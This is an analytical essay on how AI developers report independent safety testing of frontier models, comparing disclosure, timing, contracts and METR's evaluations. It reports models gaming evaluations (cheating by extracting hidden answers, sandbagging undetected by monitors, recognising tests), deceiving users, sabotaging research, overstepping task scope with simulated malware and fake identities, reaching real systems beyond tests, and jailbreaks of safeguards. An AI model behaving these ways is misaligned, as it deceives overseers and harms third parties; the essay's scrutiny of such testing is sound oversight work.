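A developer's staff often use a new model for weeks before its public release, and they may give it access to the company's code and computers. The Future of Life Institute reports that outside testers finished their safety tests of GPT-5 only after OpenAI had deployed the model broadly inside the company.

If deployment means public release, as the lawmakers proposed, OpenAI did nothing wrong here, because the tests came first. But METR was testing whether GPT-5 could sabotage research or copy itself to other computers, and a model could do either inside the company, where it may have more access than any customer would give it. For such risks, a test that ends after broad internal use has begun is late in much the same way as UK AISI's test of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

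The Institute gives only the order in which the testing of GPT-5 and its internal rollout were completed, so some testers may have started early and reported serious results before OpenAI's staff had the model. The finding also does not show that OpenAI did worse than Google or Anthropic, because the Institute has no answer to the same question for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI disclosed this unflattering fact about itself, and the same may be true of the other two companies.

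### Which version the outsiders tested

OpenAI gave GPT-5's outside testers both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, the versions it was considering for release. This is the best arrangement on record because early access gives the company time to fix what the testers find, and access to the launch candidates lets the testers check whether the fixes worked.

| Launch | What outsiders tested | How the developer connected the results to the released model |
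|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The preview version of 6 May, among possible others | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-5 | Early checkpoints and final launch candidates | Testers had the launch candidates themselves |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Snapshots from before release, including an early one for UK AISI | Anthropic compared outside findings with its own work on the snapshots and final versions |
| Gemini 3 Pro | A "similar earlier version" | Google compared the capabilities of the two versions and ran a few more tests |
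| Gemini 4 Argon | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

According to the Future of Life Institute, UK AISI and Apollo Research sent Anthropic summaries of their initial findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that Anthropic could reproduce them and compare them with its own investigations. This partly makes up for the difference between the tested snapshot and the final model. If Anthropic saw the same behaviour in the snapshot as UK AISI did, and then saw less of it in the final model, the improvement is probably real, although Anthropic's own staff checked the final model.

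Google disclosed that outsiders had tested a "similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro, and wrote that the final version "did not present a material capability change". It based this judgement on comparisons of the versions on automated benchmarks and other tests of coding, reasoning, languages and general behaviour. If these comparisons had shown meaningful new capabilities, Google would have considered repeating its tests for severe risks.

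Google also used the earlier version for much of its internal testing, including its full set of CBRN evaluations. It then did "limited additional testing" on the final version as a precaution and found no reason to start again. Google therefore treated the earlier version as an adequate substitute for the final one in both the outside tests and its own CBRN tests.

This is a reasonable way to save time if the comparison can detect differences that matter. Google didn't publish how much the two versions differed or how large a difference it would have considered material. Readers therefore can't check Google's judgement, and the outside testers couldn't either unless Google let them try the final version.

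### What can change between a checkpoint and the release

Developers usually continue training a model after saving a checkpoint, for example by rewarding it for good answers or showing it examples of requests to refuse. This further training can add or remove skills and change how the model behaves under pressure. They can also change the hidden instructions the model receives with each conversation, the tools it can use, and the filters around it.

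Readers can see such changes in Google's May 2025 model card, which reports results for the March and May versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro side by side. The two versions are about six weeks apart.

| Test | March version | May version |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | 70.4% | 75.6% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| Understanding images (Vibe-Eval) | 69.4% | 65.6% |
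| Hacking challenges solved, out of 48 | 21 | 22 |
| Following instructions safely, compared with Gemini 1.5 Pro | +4.3% | +10.9% |

The May version wrote code better and did slightly worse at mathematics and images, though some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Its total on the hacking challenges hardly changed, although it solved two more medium challenges and one fewer easy one. A tester who had studied the March version would have had a good idea of the May version's overall hacking skill, but could have been wrong about a particular attack.

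Google repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests on the May version. It did not repeat the tests for CBRN, automating AI research or deception, because the March results gave it confidence that the May version would stay below the CCLs. Some of its confidence in the March version had in turn come from Gemini 2.0. Each step may be reasonable, but a developer that always compares a model with its immediate predecessor can miss small changes that add up over several versions.

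Capability is also easier to compare than safeguards are. If a tester finds a jailbreak in a checkpoint, the developer may train the final model to resist it, and the published finding then makes the released model look worse than it is. The same training might also introduce a new weakness that no outside tester has looked for. A finding of no "material capability change" gives little reassurance about safeguards, or about a tendency to deceive, which late training could plausibly alter.

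Bankston raised a related concern about Google's practice of publishing one full report per model family. According to Kahn and Nolan, he warned that a version fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the model it came from. If Google published no separate results for such versions, the public could see outside test results only for the original model.

Testing only the final version would be worse, since the company would learn of any serious finding just before launch, when it is least willing to wait. The better solution is to test early and then repeat the most important tests on the launch candidate. OpenAI's arrangement for GPT-5 allowed this, but it is unclear how many of the nine testers used both versions.

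### The order of events for Gemini 4 Argon

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in stages. On 30 September 2026 it began giving the model to a set of trusted cyber defenders while taking part in the US government's voluntary process. Its own engineers were already using Argon for daily work such as debugging and moving large codebases, according to The Indian Express. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, as saying that trusted defenders and Google's internal teams would get the model "without cyber guardrails".

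The long safety report came out after that announcement, on 13 October 2026, 13 days after the limited release. Google updated the model card and published Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, on the same day. It is unconfirmed whether a shorter document was publicly available in the meantime.

By the lawmakers' definition, this was probably an improvement on 2025. A model that only selected partners can use is not publicly accessible, so Google published in time if it opened Argon to everyone on or after 13 October. The date of that wider release is unconfirmed. The definition of deployment also matters under California's SB 53, and it is unclear how the state would treat a release to selected defenders.

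The limited release still carried risk, because the first users had the version with the fewest restrictions. In the report's summary, quoted in Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model without mitigations was approaching the CCL for help with serious cyberattacks. Defenders used the model for almost two weeks before the public could read Google's full assessment of the danger, though there is a good argument for giving them such a model first so that they can fix software flaws before attackers find them.

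Google was also still changing the safeguards. It said on 30 September that it would "iterate on guardrails" before making Argon widely available. Hindustan Times reports that Google wanted to strengthen its defences against misuse and prompt injection, its monitoring for misalignment, and the sealed environments in which the model runs. Outsiders who tested Argon's safeguards in September may therefore have tested different ones from those that protect the public release. It is unconfirmed when the outside testers worked on Argon and which version they used. UK AISI, at least, seems to have had access to Argon before its wide release, whereas it did not have access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before that model's release.

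## What the companies' safety reports say the testers found

In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google summarises what outside testers found in six areas of risk but gives no numerical results. The summaries take up just under 800 words of a 25-page document. Some findings are unflattering, such as the model's "substantial propensity" to deceive in certain situations.

A company's summary of an outside test is most useful if it identifies the tester, describes the method, gives numbers, reports any disagreement with the company's own results and explains how the findings affected the release. Google does not identify the testers in any of the six areas, and its coverage of the other points varies.

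| Area | What the testers did | What they found | Numbers | Google's comparison with its own results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Red teaming based on scenarios | Trained users saved time, others gained little | None | Consistent |
| Radiological and nuclear | A "series of evaluations" | "Moderate" potential for misuse | A rating on a four-step scale | Consistent |
| Cybersecurity | Tasks loosely based on the stages of real attacks | Faster than people at some tasks, weaker on hard ones | None | Consistent |
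| Harmful manipulation | Prompts about extremism and harm to democracy | Few openly harmful responses | About 75,000 prompts, no rate | A "useful complement" |
| AI research | Tests of the ability to sabotage research | Better at sabotage than earlier Gemini models, but unreliable | None | Consistent |
| Misalignment | Scenarios in which deception or sabotage pays off | Substantial tendency to deceive in limited circumstances | None | No direct comparison |

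Google says only once how the findings affected the release, for all the areas together. It writes that they "informed the CCL determination", meaning its judgement that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any critical capability level.

### Weapons

The chemical and biological testers found that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for technically trained users. It gave less trained users "minimal and sometimes negative utility", because its answers lacked detail and added little to what was openly available. Google's own specialists largely agreed. They found the answers mostly accurate, but the main benefit to an attacker was saving time.

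This is the most convincing agreement in the report, since both sides had experts work through threat scenarios and either could have found something the other had missed. But it leaves open how worried readers should be about the trained users. Google's threshold concerns "low to medium resourced actors", which could include someone with plenty of training, such as a biology graduate working alone. Saving such a person a week on a two-year project would hardly matter, but saving a year might matter a great deal. Google doesn't say how much time the trained users saved.

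Google treats Panoplia Laboratories' trial with novices in a similar way. It calls the preliminary results a "useful signal" and counts them among the evidence that Gemini 3 Pro would not give dangerous help. It does not report how the novices who used AI performed compared with those who had only the internet.

An outside opinion would have been especially useful here because Google had recently changed how it judges these risks. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold for CBRN, and at first Google could not rule out that it had also reached the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, the set of biology questions, but did not reach the alert threshold. In the meantime, Google had updated its framework, which had concentrated on a model's capability, to consider how much harm the model would add in the real world. Google may be right that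 the old threshold was too sensitive. Its report doesn't mention whether the outside testers had a view on the new one.

For radiological and nuclear risks, the testers rated the model's potential for misuse as moderate, on a scale of minimal, moderate, significant and catastrophic. Google calls this consistent with its own evaluations, in which its experts found "minimal uplift" in all four CBRN fields. The two ratings may well be compatible, because potential for misuse covers more than uplift, the extra help a model gives compared with a web search, but the testers still chose a rating one step above "minimal". Google does not define the steps of the scale or give the ratings of earlier Gemini models, so readers can't tell whether "moderate" is normal for a model of this kind.

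The nuclear results contain a similar discrepancy. Google's own experts found the model's nuclear answers generally accurate and actionable, but with little new information. In its summary of the outside tests, Google writes that the answers were not actionable or complete enough to provide significant uplift. The two groups may have asked different questions, but Google doesn't say whether they did.

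### Cyberattacks and manipulation

Gemini 3 Pro reached an alert threshold only in cybersecurity, so the outside findings should have mattered most there. The testers based their tasks loosely on MITRE ATT&CK and the Unified Kill Chain, two standard descriptions of how attackers work. They found the model faster than people at some tasks, such as basic reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). They also found, in Google's words, that "hard tasks remain more difficult to complete", which would be true of almost any model on almost any test.

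In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, each of which tests a single step of an attack, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. (Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6.) It solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulate a whole attack, a result that Google calls preliminary. The model's limit therefore lay somewhere between a single step and a complete attack. An outside test with attacks of two, three and four steps might have located that limit. The outside testers may have run one, but the summary does not include success rates at any level of difficulty.

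The manipulation test is the only outside test for which Google reports a sample size. The testers sent about 75,000 prompts to see how readily the model would engage with subjects like radicalisation, and judged the responses with a classification model that experts had validated. Google reports the rate of overtly harmful responses as "low". That could mean 0.1% (75 responses) or 1% (750 responses), and a company would respond differently to those two rates.

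Google was right not to call this result consistent with its own, because the two tests measured different things. Google recruited 610 people online and measured whether talking to a chatbot changed their opinions, or their willingness to donate or sign a petition, more than reading flashcards did. Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more so than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The CCL concerns this ability to change minds. A model could refuse nearly every request for extremist material and still be very persuasive, so the outside result neither supports nor undermines Google's conclusion about the CCL.

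### Sabotage and deception

The outside findings on sabotage and deception are more informative, though they also lack numbers. At least one outside evaluator tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could sabotage AI research, for example by secretly damaging Google's work on its successor while in use inside the company. The model was better at this than earlier Gemini models but did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage. The testers concluded that it probably could not cause a catastrophe on its own this way, and Google's experts agreed.

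Google's main test in this area, RE-Bench, measures skill at machine learning research, not sabotage. Google's closest equivalent to a sabotage test is a set of challenges on stealth (getting round oversight) and situational awareness (working out and using details of the model's own circumstances). Gemini 3 Pro performed much like its predecessors on those challenges, whereas the outside testers saw an increase in a dangerous ability. Google doesn't discuss this difference, though it could easily come from the tests themselves and both sides thought the risk was low.

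The most critical finding that Google published about Gemini 3 Pro concerns deception. Testers put the model in situations where it could gain an advantage by deceiving a user or developer about what it had done, and in some of them it showed a substantial tendency to do so. Google's experts accepted that such behaviour could occasionally affect people who use Gemini as an agent, but argued that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was too poor at stealth and situational awareness. In Google's tests, it had completed 1 of 4 stealth challenges and 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges.

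This argument is sensible if the model performed as well as it could in those tests. But Google also reported that in several transcripts Gemini 3 Pro identified its environment as artificial, and in one it raised the possibility that its reviewer was an AI it could manipulate with a prompt injection. Google looked for sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose because it detects that it is being tested, and found none. The reassurance about the outside testers' finding therefore depends on Google's own tests and its own check of those tests.

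Google also omits what the testers found about the model's tendency to sabotage research when nobody was monitoring it, though it reports their findings on the model's tendency to deceive people about its actions. The other outside test, on AI research, measured whether the model was able to sabotage research, not whether it tended to. If the model never attempted sabotage, Google could easily have said so.

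### What Google leaves out of its summaries

Google describes its own tests of Gemini 3 Pro in much more detail than the outside tests, whose summaries mostly give only conclusions. It made 75 attempts at each hacking challenge and counted the challenge as solved if at least one succeeded. It acknowledges that the model found an unintended shortcut in two of the eleven challenges it solved. It also gives confidence intervals for its research tests. Readers can use this information to dispute Google's conclusions.

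Earlier reports showed a similar contrast, with the three companies documenting their own tests fairly well. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. All three reports, including Google's, were among the most detailed of spring 2025, and each contained useful details that the other two lacked.

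Google did not report what share of the 75,000 responses was harmful, or how often the model deceived its testers. Security concerns do little to explain these omissions. Google may have left such numbers for the testers to publish, but it did not tell readers whose results to look for.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries

OpenAI named the nine testers of GPT-5 and the subjects each covered, so it clearly did better than Google on the first question. It is unconfirmed how many of the testers' methods and results OpenAI included in its own report. The closest OpenAI report for comparison is the GPT-5.5 system card, from April 2026, five months after Gemini 3 Pro.

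In that card, OpenAI attributes outside findings to particular organisations in the headings. One section covers CAISI's evaluation of the model's biological capabilities, and three others cover the cyber evaluations by Irregular, CAISI and UK AISI. The three cyber sections begin on pages 32 and 33, and the next subject begins on page 34, so OpenAI did not need much more space than Google to say whose findings they were.

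After UK AISI broke through GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI changed them and launched the model. According to Transformer, UK AISI could not properly test whether the final configuration worked. OpenAI relied on other outside red teaming, which it said had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak.

That assurance is limited, because blocking jailbreaks that testers have already found does not show that new ones will fail. Transformer goes further, arguing that nobody outside OpenAI could know whether the model was safe to release. That is slightly overstated, since other outsiders tested the final safeguards, but UK AISI had found the vulnerability and was best placed to check the fix. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro contains too little about the outside tests for a similar argument.

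The biology chapter of an Anthropic system card, apparently the one for Claude Opus 4.5, also names a tester in a heading, "ASL-4 red teaming with the CAISI". ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's scale of risk. The ASL-3 tests measure whether a model can help people with little expertise do the core work of creating a biological threat, and ASL-4 is the next level up. If the card is for Opus 4.5, CAISI took part in testing a model from the same round as Gemini 3 Pro. The section takes up less than a page. Near the end, the card has a separate section called "Third party assessments".

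Google's account covers more risks than Anthropic's account of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from a few weeks earlier. Both of the testers named for Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on misalignment, and the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic had not evaluated the model for chemical risk, either internally or with outsiders. Google published outside findings on chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as hacking, manipulation, sabotage and deception. However, Anthropic's account gave readers more help in judging whom to believe.

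### Whether Google's longer report says more about outside tests

Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon is 217 pages long, almost nine times the length of its 25-page report on Gemini 3 Pro, but the space for outside findings grew much less. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, those findings filled roughly two pages, or about 8%. In the Gemini 4 Argon report, each of the four sections on outside testing starts one page before the next section, so each takes up less than two pages and together they take up less than eight, or under 4% of the report.

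The summaries could still be longer than before in absolute terms. Google gave the manipulation test of Gemini 3 Pro one paragraph of about 70 words, so even half a page would be an improvement. A good table of results would be more useful than several pages of description, but it is unconfirmed whether Google used any extra space for success rates and descriptions of methods or for more statements that the results were consistent.

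Most of the added pages are Google's own assessments. The chapter on manipulation has about eleven pages on whether the model reached the CCL, followed by the short section on outside testing. Google also added assessments of how far it has automated its AI research and whether it could lose control of its models. Zvi generally welcomed the length but complained that he often found scores he could not interpret. He also accused Google of choosing between two older Gemini models for its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead. If he is right, readers have more of Google's evidence but some of it is still hard to judge, and outside results would be a useful check.

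The most interesting outside findings on Gemini 3 Pro concerned deception and sabotage. Judging by the headings, Google's assessments of loss of control on pages 63 to 89 have no section on independent testing. Google may have put outside findings on these topics in the overview or in the alignment assessment that starts on page 90. If it omitted them, the report is less informative about deception and sabotage than its much shorter predecessor.

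The omission would be serious because Google can no longer dismiss a finding of deception as it did for Gemini 3 Pro, on the grounds that the model lacks stealth and situational awareness. In the passage Zvi quotes, Google writes that it cannot rule out that Argon, without mitigations, is approaching Google's threshold for these abilities. It also cannot rule out that the unmitigated model is approaching the CCL for biological risks. So if outsiders found that Argon deceives people in some circumstances, Google would have to rely on its safeguards and monitoring.

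### GPT-6 Astra and the Claude Opus 5 models

OpenAI published unfavorable outside findings on GPT-6 Astra and named the tester. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a summary of the system card by the analyst firm Futurum Group, reports that UK AISI found the model acting beyond the scope of its task in a minority of cases, even when the instructions made the scope explicit. These actions included simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others will install. Forkast, a trade publication, adds that the model created fake identities and pushed malware into code repositories during the simulations.

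Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data much less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group. It also found signs that the model recognised the evaluation in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. The second finding makes the first harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

The effect could be large. Suppose an older model never recognises a test and falsifies data in 10% of samples. (All the numbers here are invented except the 41.1%.) A newer model also falsifies data in 10% of the samples it thinks are real, but never in the 41.1% where it recognises the test. Its overall rate would be 5.9%, which looks like a big improvement even though it would behave the same way in real use. Checking whether this happened with Astra would require separate falsification rates for the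 samples with and without signs of recognition.

*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* similarly criticises OpenAI for treating some of the model's "better aligned" behaviour in the system card as good news when it might be a warning sign. According to the same Futurum Group summary, Astra writes shorter and more compressed reasoning than Sol, which gives monitors less to work with, and in adversarial tests it could underperform on purpose without being detected by monitors built to catch this. Apollo's 41.1% may therefore be too low, if the model sometimes recognised a test without writing anything about it. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the decline in how well it can monitor the model.

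OpenAI was less clear about what outsiders contributed to testing its safeguards. It writes in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that the model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol, based on its own offline tests and on "internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation". "Remediation" implies that OpenAI fixed at least some of the problems testers found. But OpenAI does not separate its staff's work from the outsiders' work, so readers cannot tell who found the problems or whether the outsiders agreed that the fixes worked. Google wrote almost the same thing about Gemini 3 Pro, saying that feedback from "internal and external" red teams helps to improve its safeguards.

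Anthropic's summary of the outside tests of Claude Opus 5.5 is unconfirmed. The nearest guide is its card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026. That card's "External testing" section is on page 11 and the next chapter starts on page 12, so the section is probably less than a page long. Anthropic could report individual findings in later chapters, as it did with CAISI's red teaming in the earlier card.

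The table below covers the same five questions for each launch. It includes GPT-5.5 because OpenAI's record for that model is clearer than its record for GPT-5.

| Launch | Tester identified | Method described | Numbers | Disagreement or doubt reported | Effect on release stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | Briefly | One sample size, no results | No disagreement | Findings "informed" the CCL decision |
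| GPT-5 | Yes | Subjects listed, methods unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Subjects listed, methods unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes, apparently CAISI | Red teaming, details unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | Unconfirmed | Hours needed to break the safeguards | UK AISI could not verify the final safeguards | OpenAI changed the safeguards, then launched |
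| Gemini 4 Argon | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | In part | Yes | Unconfirmed | Jailbreak tests led to fixes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

### How the findings affected release decisions

None of these reports is known to describe an outside finding that stopped or delayed a launch. The testers may never have found anything bad enough, or the companies may have fixed problems in time or launched despite them. Readers could tell which of these happened only if a company published the plans it had made before the results arrived.

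Google writes that outside findings "informed" its decision on Gemini 3 Pro, but it gives no example of a change that followed from them. It gives other reasons for the measures it does explain. It continued to deploy its cyber safeguards because the model had passed an alert threshold on Google's own hacking challenges, and it kept its CBRN safeguards as a precaution even though the model had not reached the alert threshold for CBRN. Google gave final approval through its internal process. The outside findings may have made Google more confident in decisions it would have made anyway, which is a legitimate use for them, but a reader cannot tell whether this happened or whether Google read the findings and ignored them.

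GPT-5.5 is the clearest example of an outside finding with a visible effect. OpenAI changed the model in response to a flaw UK AISI found, but launched it without waiting for the institute to confirm the repair. Anthropic published the flaws that UK AISI found in Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so readers can at least ask what Anthropic did about each one.

For Astra, OpenAI introduced what it calls a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which can apparently prevent staff from using a model internally until the model passes. This is closer to a veto than anything in Google's account of Gemini 3 Pro, but it seems to be OpenAI's own procedure, and whether outsiders take any part in it is unconfirmed.

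### Disclosure when outside tests went wrong

In 2026 all three companies had cybersecurity evaluations in which a model reached real systems outside the test. Anthropic announced its first three cases on 30 July, and OpenAI disclosed in August that two outside partners had found incidents of this kind. Google's case, the only known one that the press revealed first, happened in May during evaluations by Irregular and became public about four months later, in September. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recounts that Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, then confirmed to reporters that Gemini had accessed the systems of three organisations, and said the model had believed they were within the scope of its test. Google may have told those organisations much earlier. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, which its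 first company-wide review had missed because it left out some sessions. Anthropic said it had notified those affected and asked METR to investigate. This case took longer to become public than Google's, but the delay came from the faulty review, and Anthropic reported the case once it found it.

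## What independent testers may publish and have published

Outside testers of unreleased OpenAI models need the company's written approval before publishing anything about their work. Anthropic has given up the right to approve what some of its evaluators publish. Whether Google's testers may publish at all is unconfirmed.

### What OpenAI's contracts allow

The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 let testers use their work for research, academic publication and teaching, but only if the use is noncommercial, reveals none of OpenAI's confidential information and has OpenAI's prior written approval. Confidential information covers unreleased models, their outputs and anything a tester discovers by using the models, so even the scores from a tester's own test are confidential.

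The rule is looser for released models. One excerpt exempts noncommercial research from confidentiality if the results come from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. The Future of Life Institute reports the same rule for GPT-5, under which testers could publish without approval after release if they tested the deployed model independently.

Testers to whom OpenAI gives deeper access can publish less without approval, because the contracts also treat unreleased snapshots of a model as confidential. Suppose a tester finds in July that an early checkpoint helps to plan an attack, and OpenAI releases a retrained model in August. The tester can repeat the test on the public model and publish that result, but it needs approval to publish the July result, and so also to publish a comparison showing whether OpenAI fixed the problem. Results from a helpful-only model need approval too,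 since the public never receives that version.

The excerpt with the looser rule for released models also ends most confidentiality obligations after two years, though trade secrets stay protected for longer. Few people would still be using the model after two years. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ.

OpenAI says it reviews testers' publications to check confidentiality and factual accuracy. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would not use this review to approve conclusions about safety. METR (2026) reported that the review changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

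METR still supports the arrangement and thinks it's reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental leaks. The understanding seems to have held so far. But in its published findings on OpenAI's models, METR has mostly judged the risk to be low, so nobody knows what would happen if it found something OpenAI badly wanted to keep quiet.

OpenAI has more control over its own safety reports. It shows testers its summary of their findings before release so they can confirm the facts, but it has the final say on what the reports include.

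### Google's and Anthropic's terms

In Google's outside tests, the company's own staff rate the harms and write the reports. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison gives publication terms for testers of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI models but none for testers of Google's. If a tester thought Google had rated a harm too low, the public could learn of the disagreement only from Google, unless the tester had some right to publish.

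Anthropic let the testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 publish after a company review, with possible redactions. In October 2026 it announced a new system with three tiers, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
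| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

METR, which is in the third tier, can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can remove only material in narrow categories fixed in advance, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the removed material.

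These are the most generous terms any of the three companies is known to have given a private tester, but not every tester gets them. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is in the first tier and needs approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic became more open as they progressed.

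### Who pays the testers

Google pays its outside testers and OpenAI offers to, though some decline. Whether Anthropic pays its testers is unconfirmed.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as UK AISI fund its work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

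A tester can depend on a developer through its parent company's business as well as through testing fees. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be financially independent of it, but one of them, Faculty, belongs to Accenture. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Faculty may do excellent work, but Accenture would have far more to lose by falling out with Anthropic than a laboratory hired for a few weeks of testing would by falling out with Google.

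### Reports under the testers' own names

METR lists 15 reports on individual models or small groups of models since 2023, and it wrote 12 of them in partnership with a developer. Of those 12, nine cover OpenAI models, five cover Anthropic models (two cover both), and none covers a Gemini model. The other three reports are about Chinese models, which METR tested without the developers' involvement. METR could presumably test a public Gemini model the same way, so the lack of Gemini reports may reflect METR's priorities as well as Google's.

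The table gives the METR reports since 2025 that cover the three companies' models and whose main results are known.

| Published | Models | Released when tested? | Access described | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | No | The model's reasoning, answers to a checklist | Further small improvements unlikely to bring severe risk |
| 19 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Apparently not | The model's reasoning, OpenAI's assurances, some confidential information | A low-risk improvement on GPT-5 |
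| 19 May 2026 | Internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Internal versions | The most capable internal models, non-public information | Agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not hide a large one from an active investigation |
| 26 June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | No | Final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, raw chain of thought | No reliable measurement, because the model cheated |

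The May 2026 report is the only known one from a private tester that covers an internal Google model. METR also drew on incidents that the companies had reported to it privately, and found that agents facing hard tasks often deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. These findings cover the four companies as a group, so readers can learn little from them about Gemini in particular.

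Other private testers have also published reports. OpenAI points to Apollo Research's report on o1 and an assessment of GPT-5 by Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs). OpenAI reviewed both before publication. METR, in partnership with Anthropic, published reports on Claude 3.7 in April 2025 and on Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore has at least one confirmed outside tester, though METR's access and findings are unconfirmed. Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, but whether it published its own report is unconfirmed.

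### What METR's account of GPT-5 adds

METR's main measurement is the time horizon, which is the length of software task an AI agent completes half the time. METR gives the agent tasks of different lengths, based on estimates of how long each would take a skilled person. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it fell to 26 minutes when the required success rate was 80%.

OpenAI could report those figures in one line of a safety report, while METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains why METR believed them. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped to establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found that the model had cheated many times. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said that greater access had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than with past models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*.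 She also said that the world was not on track to handle safely the models that would follow, which a company would be unlikely to say in its own launch document.

METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist of assurances. It used the same approach three months later for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a successor built for programming, and METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers for that model. OpenAI stated, for example, that:

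- it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning
- it knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results
- it had shared any internal tools known to improve the model's performance drastically
- it did not rely on the model for critical safety work inside the company

METR wrote that it had assumed these statements were true without verifying them. If OpenAI had overlooked an internal tool that made the model much better at long tasks, METR's estimate would be too low and METR would have no way of knowing. Someone who read only that METR had judged the risk to be low would not learn that the judgement depended partly on unverified statements from OpenAI.

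METR also showed how much its own choices affected the result. Its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to almost 6 hours. Counting the model's cheating as success would have raised the estimate to 3 hours and 50 minutes, and leaving out seven faulty tasks would have raised it to 3 hours and 28 minutes. METR thought neither change affected its conclusion.

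Readers can also follow the argument from the score to the risk. METR was worried about AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast and AI that can survive on its own while people try to shut it down. It projected past progress on aggressive assumptions and got a time horizon of about 13 hours by April 2026, which it considered too short for either. It added that agents usually do worse in messy real situations than on tests. Some agents that could solve hour-long programming tasks had made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine. Sceptics can dispute any of these steps. They could argue, for instance, that a breakthrough could break the trend, which METR said it couldn't rule out.

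METR also reports that it did not test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for alignment or for help with weapons. It had assessed the risk of sabotage inside OpenAI for GPT-5 but did not do so for this model, partly because a convincing assessment might need much closer collaboration with the company.

By June 2026 the method was close to breaking down. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR could treat the cheating in three ways, and they gave very different time horizons:

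| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

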